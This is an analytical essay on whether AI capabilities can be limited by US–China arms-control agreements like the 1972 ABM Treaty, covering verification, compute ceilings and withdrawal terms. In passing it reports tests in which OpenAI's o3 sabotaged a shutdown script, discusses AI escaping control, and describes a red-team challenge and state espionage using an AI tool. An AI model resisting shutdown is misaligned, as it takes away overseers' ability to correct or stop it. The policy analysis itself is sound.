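Missile defences were convenient to limit in 1972 because they had one purpose, were expensive and were not certain to work, and only two countries could build large ones. AI differs in each of these respects. It has too many uses and too much proven value to be limited as a whole, and a country confident of winning the race might refuse even a narrow limit. Private ownership and the number of countries involved would mainly make an agreement harder to run. AI might also escape its owner's control, which no interceptor could do, and this difference favours restraint.

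Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, examine why some past attempts to restrict weapons worked. Governments have to want a limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. They also have to be able to keep to the limit, which takes a clear rule, control over their own forces, a way to check the other side and as few participants as possible. Chemical weapons are less terrible than nuclear ones, yet most governments have renounced them because they are also far less useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

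### One model, many uses

One AI model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email campaign at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector counting equipment would see no change. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, therefore call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They see it as a general capability, and they think countries really compete over its inputs: chips, the machines that make chips, electricity and skilled people. They want the United States to deny those inputs to China, not to negotiate. (An end note discloses that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

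Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, so those uses alone do not prevent an agreement. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two other things matter: how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely a country uses the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to come close. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come close will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe applied this test to 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time.

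| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked from outside or with restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Spacecraft after 1970, cyberweapons: no agreements |

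Rockets moved into the category that is easiest to limit because of where the superpowers chose to put them. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their space programme as for their ICBMs. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s ICBMs were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from surface pads, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

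Unlike the talks on missile defences, three rounds of negotiation on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet delegates repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans refused.

Missile defences were much more like rockets in silos than like spacecraft. An interceptor beside a huge radar had no civilian equivalent, and satellites could photograph it without exposing anything else. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to resemble spacecraft. Software may be the only thing that makes a system military, and inspecting it could reveal both industrial and military secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

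The evidence for that forecast is limited. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and in one of them, biological weapons, governments reached an agreement, though with no way to verify it. They also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because governments would gain little from jointly limiting them. AI is largely a technology of this kind, so the forecast extends their theory beyond the cases they tested. The forecast still seems right for AI in general. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to 19th-century governments agreeing not to industrialise.

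Those governments did regulate particular industrial products, including submarines and poison gas, with mixed results. An AI agreement could likewise restrict something visible, as the ABM Treaty did. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run.

Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also weakens their claim that there is nothing to count. They write that computing hours cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want strict export controls on the chips that supply those hours. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can track them well enough to support some kind of cap. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a country can stop its own exports without knowing what is inside its rival's buildings, while a treaty requires that knowledge. This is a good reason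 to expect a treaty to be harder than an export ban, but the difficulty is in verifying compliance and does not make the whole idea a category error.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed but argues that superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which stand out, and nothing else in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. But companies train their best commercial models in the same kind of data centre. From outside, a training run for next year's product may look the same as one for superintelligence, so a limit would have to apply to both. The paper also concedes that the project would stand out less if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computation.

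### A technology that works and pays

Limiting Safeguard was not much of a sacrifice because it promised so little protection, but AI's usefulness to armed forces and spies is already evident. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Five months earlier, the company had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, though only about four of the intrusions succeeded.

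AI also differs from missile defences in who pays for it. The American government was the only customer for Safeguard, so Congress could restrain it by refusing to pay. Private investors fund much of AI. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a partnership of OpenAI and other companies to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure, although Dodge and Hochberg note that spending has lagged well behind. Companies will continue to build AI if Congress does nothing, so AI's supporters, unlike Safeguard's, do not need to win a vote.

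No government is likely to give up AI that its companies sell and its armed forces use. Advocates of restraint can reply that an agreement should cover AI that does not yet exist, such as superintelligence, which no army relies on and no company earns money from. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it, citing the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed.

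This is the best available answer, but it will not stay good for long. Companies approach superintelligence through a series of products, each useful in itself, and an agreement would have to stop them at a point many people would find arbitrary. Poor forecasts also weaken early bans. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the rule technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The ABM Treaty's drafters had similar trouble with lasers.

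The value of existing AI makes an agreement to limit superintelligence harder to reach, but it need not prevent one unless it leads both governments to believe they would be better off with superintelligence than without it.

### Companies

Private companies built missile defences too. Bell Laboratories designed Nike Zeus, but only the government could buy it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) stresses that governments develop nuclear weapons and guard them closely, whereas private firms lead in AI and the American armed forces depend on those firms for new technology. A government that wants its country to lead in AI will hesitate to burden them with rules. The experts who advise on AI safety also tend to have closer ties to business than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes did.

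A government can keep an agreement only if it controls everyone who might break it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Britain and Germany, which avoided bombing each other's cities until August 1940. That month, German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A company that carelessly exceeded a training limit could similarly convince a rival government that the agreement was over.

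In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful about companies. Businesses have often joined schemes that restrict them because members could charge higher prices, outsiders lost customers, or governments offered help with compliance. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. AI companies might accept rules to keep selling to governments.

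The comparison works well for rules about how companies build military AI, but less well for a ceiling on the most capable models. Chemical manufacturers gave up nerve gas, which was never an important part of their business, while a ceiling would require the leading AI companies to give up their next main product. They would probably fight it in legislatures and courts.

Governments can overrule private AI developers, as they do companies that handle dangerous materials, so private ownership makes an agreement harder but not impossible. It might also make cheating more visible. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial developers to keep announcing their breakthroughs because they need investors and customers.

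Dodge and Hochberg raise a more serious objection, that the rules would bind one country's companies more tightly than the other's. They argue that American courts enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored the rules. The objection has some merit. In 1987 Congress stopped Reagan from testing space weapons under the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, and no Soviet institution had comparable power over the Soviet government. An agreement therefore could not rely on each country to police itself, but the ABM Treaty did not rely on that either.

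### Other countries and open-weight models

The ABM Treaty needed only two signatures because no other country could build a large missile defence or threaten to overwhelm one. Lamberth and Scharre think the small number of parties made up for the treaty's complicated rules. When a technology is more widespread, more governments have to agree to limit it.

AI spreads easily once someone has trained it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. Lamberth and Scharre noted in 2023 that open versions of two leading models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, had appeared within 14 and 15 months of the originals. They also noted that a language model Meta had tried to restrict had leaked onto a message board. According to Dodge and Hochberg, American and Chinese technology companies were offering DeepSeek's R1 to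 their own customers within weeks of its release.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Lamberth and Scharre conclude that governments have the most control at the training stage. An agreement could restrict new training runs and bar companies from publishing the parameters of models above a certain level, much as the ABM Treaty barred each country from giving missile defences to others. Such an agreement could do little about models already in circulation.

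Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States and China could manage this alone. They propose a "cartel" of leading governments and companies that would agree on standards to keep military AI recognisable and sell advanced systems only to those who adopted them. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that denied India sensitive technology until 2008. A chip cartel would have some power over outsiders for now, because only a few countries control the equipment for making the best chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

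The contrast with 1972 is also smaller than it appears. China already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was signed, and the two superpowers could leave China out only because its force was small. Once North Korea and others seemed likely to acquire long-range missiles, many Americans no longer wanted a treaty that bound only Moscow and Washington. An AI agreement between the two leading countries might also begin while everyone else was well behind. It would face the same pressure sooner if training became cheap enough for many countries.

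### When one side leads

Scholars often argue that rivals negotiate limits only when they are roughly equal. In 1972 the superpowers could destroy each other, and Moscow refused every unequal offer. Dodge and Hochberg believe the United States is now ahead of China in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them. They conclude that any limit would help China, which would use it to slow the United States down.

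The United States signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 even though it led in missile-defence technology, or at least the Pentagon thought it did. The equality that mattered was in each side's ability to retaliate, and an American lead in AI has not so far taken that ability away from China. Being behind also doesn't always make a government want limits. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to discuss nuclear arms control until it has caught up. Whether a government that is behind wants limits probably depends on whether it expects to catch up. If China did want AI limits because it was behind, that would explain why it might sign, but it would not show that it planned to cheat.

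A government confident of winning the race can rule out an equal bargain, if winning carries no danger of its own. Suppose each government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and mutual restraint at 0.5. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 to it and 0.2 to its rival, so the leader refuses restraint that the rival would gladly accept. When their chances are equal, racing is worth 0.5 to each, the same as restraint.

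### A danger that both sides share

An interceptor that failed missed its target, whereas an AI system capable of defeating a great power's armed forces might do its worst damage by effectively pursuing aims that its owner never intended. Even Dodge and Hochberg take this problem seriously, citing tests from May 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when testers had told it to allow the shutdown.

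Suppose the race might end in a catastrophe that both governments value at 0, the same as defeat. The value of racing is then the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Mutual restraint is still worth 0.5.

| Risk of catastrophe | Racing, for the leader | Racing, for its rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

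The leader prefers mutual restraint if it estimates the risk at more than 37.5 per cent. Below that, an unequal agreement could still suit both sides. At a risk of 20 per cent, both would do better with a bargain worth 0.7 to the leader and 0.3 to its rival than by racing. A proud government might still reject such terms, as Moscow firmly did in 1971.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring military dominance should also think the race extremely dangerous. One country could pull far ahead of every other only if its AI improved very fast, which would give researchers little time to learn how to control it. A system able to overpower foreign armies would also do more damage if it escaped control. The race could also lead a rival to attack the project before it was finished, or allow the few people in charge of a successful project to overthrow their own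 country's democracy. If each of these three dangers independently had a 25 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 58 per cent.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, the two countries would need only modest confidence in each other, and checks on compliance could be far from perfect.

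That result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each government would need to be at least 50 per cent sure of the other. The earlier example gives a stricter test. A country that races alone is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, so cheating is worth 1 minus the risk of catastrophe. Mutual restraint is worth 0.5, so it is more attractive than cheating only if the risk is above 50 per cent. When the leader puts the risk between 37.5 and 50 per cent, it prefers an agreement to a race but prefers cheating to keeping the agreement, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore holds for governments that think a race is more likely than not to end badly, and few governments are likely to be so pessimistic.

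A shared danger also gives a state no reason to stop alone. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for Americans. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it.

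Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this into a general objection. If a rival will deploy its system anyway, a government faces the risk of catastrophe whether or not it deploys one too. The risk cancels out when the government compares its two choices, however large it is. In the example above, a government with an even chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.05 from racing, even at a 90 per cent risk, and nothing from letting its rival race alone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which governments rationally deploy something they expect to do more harm than good. An article for the Lowy Institute argues that Washington and Beijing are already in it.

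The risk of catastrophe cancels out completely only if a government's own choice does not change it and the government minds defeat as much as catastrophe. Either assumption may be false. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. If a government values catastrophe at 0, defeat at 0.3 and victory at 1, and joining the race would raise the risk from 20 to 70 per cent because both sides would hurry, then holding back is worth 0.24, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth just under 0.20. But stopping alone is worthwhile only under assumptions this strong, so Tan's argument is a powerful one against unilateral restraint.

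Tan's model is a weaker argument against an agreement. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable if countries can choose it before the race begins. Tan assumes the race is under way and the opponent will keep accelerating. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also well into a race in 1969, and they stopped part of it by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's. Tan also proposes a way out, in which the winner shares the prize so that coming second is less disastrous.

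Tan's claim that smaller disasters would not slow the race depends on the same assumption. If a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, it would value racing at 0.72. If an accident raised its estimate of that risk to 40 per cent, the value would fall to 0.48, just below that of mutual restraint. The accident could therefore change the leader's decision if a workable agreement were available, but not if the other side would refuse to hold back.

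The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years even though missile defence was a Prisoner's Dilemma for a government that wanted to be the only one protected. An AI agreement would not need Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma either, provided that governments could not gain by cheating. Vaynman and Volpe set two conditions for that: nobody could keep a lead secret for long, and a secret lead would not bring an overwhelming advantage. A national missile defence met both, because it took years to build where others could see it and its first few sites protected very little. Superintelligence might meet neither if recursive self-improvement could turn a hidden project's small lead into a decisive one within months.

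## Whether a breach of an AI limit would be found in time

A hidden breach does little harm if the other side can detect it and respond before the violator gains a useful capability. Detection and response together must therefore take less than the breakout time, which is the time from the start of the breach until the violator has that capability.

The table applies this test to a missile-defence radar and to two ways of breaking a limit on AI training. The figures are illustrative, and those for the radar follow the estimated dates at Krasnoyarsk. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 4 to 12 months for building a leading data centre. The table uses the longer figure from each range, and its detection times for AI are assumptions.

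| | Large radar | Secret data centre, then a training run | Training run in an existing data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 72 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Time to detect the breach | 30 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Time left to respond | 42 months | 8 months | 2 months |

On the shorter estimates, the secret data centre would finish its run after seven months, a month before anyone noticed the building.

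Even the radar failed this test, since Moscow took more than six years after its discovery to agree to demolish it. The delay did little harm because the radar could not defend anything without interceptors. A finished AI model, however, might be useful at once, and its owner could hide copies of it. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after the model is finished provides "information, not a warning".

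Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if all countries had decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that make them. Their draft agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. That would make breakout much faster, so the agreement relies on close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules.

### What a monitor could see

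A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips at one site or several closely linked sites, along with power, cooling and fast networks. Few factories can make these chips, so a monitor could compare the number sold with the number in declared data centres. It could also look for unexplained power use and check operators' records of how the chips were used.

Daley gives an example that uses these records. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Operators would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint technical body would compare them with the chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match. This would give each government warning of the other's progress without capping it, so it is less restrictive than most of the proposals described earlier.

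Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips. They think it is too early to rely on remote checks, which an owner could defeat by not updating a chip's software. The inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. For medium-sized runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

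A better algorithm may be a short piece of code, and a trained model's weights are a file, so satellites and power meters cannot detect either. They also cannot show whether a computing run is for a commercial product or a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

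Others are more optimistic about checking how a data centre uses its chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 forum post, describes a draft design by Cankaya that would let adversaries do this without trusting each other, and concludes that countries could stop racing whenever they wanted. The design might make an agreement possible, but Daley thinks no such system has been proven to withstand a determined government.

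### Why inspections are hard to accept

Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why arms control so often fails if a government can reassure its rival by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access that reassures a rival also gives it information it could use in a war.

In the model, one state could arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal (the security requirement).

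Suppose that in each period a cheat pays a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of completing new weapons, and that the weapons are worth *G* to it. It loses the deal if the weapons appear or if the monitor notices the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the most the other state could offer it for keeping the deal. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay as long as

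(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fought now, the monitoring state would get 70, the other state would get 20, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 10. With its new weapons, the second state would get 80. *S* is then 10 and *G* is 60, and we can set *k* at 1.

| | 10% chance of completing the weapons in each period | 15% chance |
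|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | 44% | 76% |
| Most the monitoring state can expect from conflict before it prefers to break the deal | 75 | 72 |

The second row reflects the security requirement. In the first case, expelling the inspectors and arming openly is worth about 25 to the inspected state, so the deal can offer the monitoring state no more than 75. If inspections showed the monitoring state where to strike and raised its prospects in a conflict from 70 to 76, it would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Shorter build times mean that inspectors have to see more, but they also reduce how much the inspectors can safely learn.

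Above about 18 per cent in this example, even certain detection at the end of each period would come too late to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming periods too short for much arming. For a four-month training run, that would mean checking the chips every few days or weeks.

Some historical cases give their argument some support. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements, including the ABM Treaty, covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military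 spending over two centuries, but there were few of these races, and other things were going wrong in each. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement between rivals possible.

A data centre would be awkward to inspect because the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check whether a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might study how the chips are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. They would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

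AI companies already guard this kind of information from each other. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version because it could help other developers. METR still saw that evidence, so a trusted outsider can examine more than it publishes. It would be much harder to find an outsider that both the US and Chinese governments would trust with such access.

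### Daley's feedback loop

Daley accepts this trade-off and argues that AI makes it worse, because solving one verification problem can make another harder. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has obeyed the rules could show how often it trains new models. A rival could combine these confirmations with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements, and store everything until it had better AI to analyse it.

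A government that fears what a rival could learn from its monitoring data will hand over less of it, which leaves the rival less sure that the government is complying. The rival may then use better AI to study the data it has, or ask for more access. Either response gives the government more reason to hold data back, so better monitoring can make an agreement less likely.

Politics can also drive demands for more verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, which was a reason to inspect, but no measurement could settle how many inspections were enough. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a full ban had also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a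 large cavity, which was possible but much harder than they implied. Opponents of an AI limit could likewise cite every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody could verify the limit, and demand more access than the other country would accept.

Daley does not measure how strong these effects are, and they would not necessarily prevent every agreement. A government that wants a deal badly enough can tolerate some leakage. Earlier negotiations had failed, but the 1987 missile treaty included inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to a milder trade-off. Daley's argument is more convincing as a warning against waiting for better sensors to solve the problem.

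Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. Engineers could design monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a country has complied, and let that country check what information has left its territory. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, though not against a hostile state. Governments could also jointly test ways of cheating before they negotiate, so that each new objection does not restart the argument. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

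All this assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. Daley acknowledges that a leading country would have little reason to give such warning if it expected its lead to bring lasting dominance.

### Sabotage needs good intelligence too

Rivals who relied on the threat of sabotage would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time, mostly through spying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they could:

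- **Poor indicators.** Chips and data centres may reveal little about progress if it comes from better algorithms or data.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough could arrive before intelligence agencies understood what they were seeing.
- **Dispersal.** Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites.
- **Provocation.** Spying to check on a project looks much like spying to steal from it.

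Its example of a missed signal is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But R1's developers used less computation than their American rivals and still more than Scher and colleagues' draft would allow, so there would have been evidence for chip inspectors to find.

False alarms may be worse than missed breaches. Suppose a country is watching 100 large AI projects, of which five are dangerous. Its agencies identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and mistakenly flag 10 per cent of the rest. On average they raise 14 alarms, about two-thirds of which are false. A false alarm would lead to a question or a visit under a treaty, but under deterrence by sabotage it could lead to an attack on an ordinary cloud-computing business.

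Each government would also know that the other might make this mistake. A government that expected an attack might attack first, as the gunfighters in Schelling's example had reason to. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommended would make such mistakes less likely, but they bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman described, so relying on sabotage does not avoid the difficulty of verification.

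### How better algorithms erode a ceiling

How long a limit on training computation stays useful depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but other estimates vary widely.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, depends on how much weight each level of capability is given; the median of the same data is 16-fold. The lowest, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, is about 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling about every 13 months, if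 the amount of computation stays fixed.

The table shows how these rates would affect the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations. That ceiling is at most a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 probably used.

| Estimate | Improvement each year | Time until 10^24 operations can do what 10^26 did at the start | Ceiling needed after two years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
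| Forethought | 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

At Epoch AI's rate, the ceiling would have to fall to 10^22 operations within two years, and the draft requires no monitoring below that level.

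The lower estimates may be more relevant under a ceiling. Some innovations save much more computation in large runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a ceiling would end that part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains are about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which matches Forethought's figure. However, the experiments were small and left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened.

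*Forecasting AI Time Horizon* gives another reason to expect slower erosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI capability. The model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving AI without more chips. If they could, a ceiling might erode fastest when governments most needed it.

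A ceiling on training is particularly weak where data are concerned, because developers can use a large model's output to train a small one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. Unless an agreement also restricted distillation, companies could use large models trained before it took effect to improve small ones trained afterwards.

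Average rates can also hide sudden jumps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In OpenAI's published figures, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This sevenfold acceleration does not measure how fast a compute ceiling would erode, because OpenAI did not hold computation constant. gw thinks OpenAI had solved old training problems and was catching up on two years of delayed research. Even so, an agreement that lowered its ceiling once a year based on past trends could fall well behind after a jump like this.

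Governments could limit perplexity itself, since it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common yardstick for AI companies. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same perplexity after the first stage but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Perplexity would also be harder for a rival to check than computation, because an inspector can estimate computation from the chips but has to test the model itself to measure its perplexity.

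### Leaving an agreement

A government can also escape a limit openly, by withdrawing or waiting for it to expire. Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, distinguishes conditions for relaxing an AI limit from conditions for ending it. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave early.

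Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new international organisation would work out conditions for safely raising the ceiling. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

Conditions for relaxing AI limits are difficult to write. In one safety test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

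Five years is also a long time for the parties to wait before reviewing a ceiling that can only rise. At Epoch AI's rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall 100,000-fold in that time. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed ceiling, but an agreement meant to hold capability steady would also need a procedure for lowering it.

Finke would let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events, as the ABM Treaty did, but on four months' notice instead of six. The notice is shorter because a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a leading data centre in as little as four months, so members might need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could build the AI that the agreement limits, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

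A shorter notice period helps the country that is leaving at the expense of those that stay. The ABM Treaty's six months suited both sides only because a national defence was so slow to build. A country leaving an AI agreement could legally spend the notice period assembling chips, preparing data and planning its training run. If it started the run as soon as the period ended, it could have a new model nine or ten months after giving notice, or seven or eight under Finke's terms.

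*METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace, the length would grow about threefold during a six-month notice period and sevenfold in ten months. Progress under a working limit would be slower, but a country that stopped complying might soon return to roughly the old pace.

The other countries would have the same six months to prepare. If they still had their chips, they could begin their own training runs on the same day, and the country that left would gain little. Six months' notice would therefore be tolerable if a lead of a few months did not matter much, but dangerous if recursive self-improvement could make such a lead decisive, because a frightened rival would then have six months to attack.

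Doubling the notice period would not remove that danger if the departing country could keep its chips ready. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing country to give up its large clusters first. This would restore some of the delay that slow radar construction provided in 1972, but only if a government that had decided to leave obeyed the rule.

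## What the United States, China and AI companies have offered to limit, 2024–2026

The United States and China have not yet agreed to forgo any AI capability. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their presidents made two pledges about military uses of AI and set up ways to discuss its dangers. American AI companies have proposed broader limits, but they disagree about how to measure what they would limit.

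### The pledge on nuclear weapons

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this wording from the White House's official summary. The pledge is non-binding and restricts only one use of AI. It also required both countries to give up very little. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear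 command systems. A government has no reason to cheat on a limit if it doesn't want the capability, so this was a much easier bargain than the one over missile defences.

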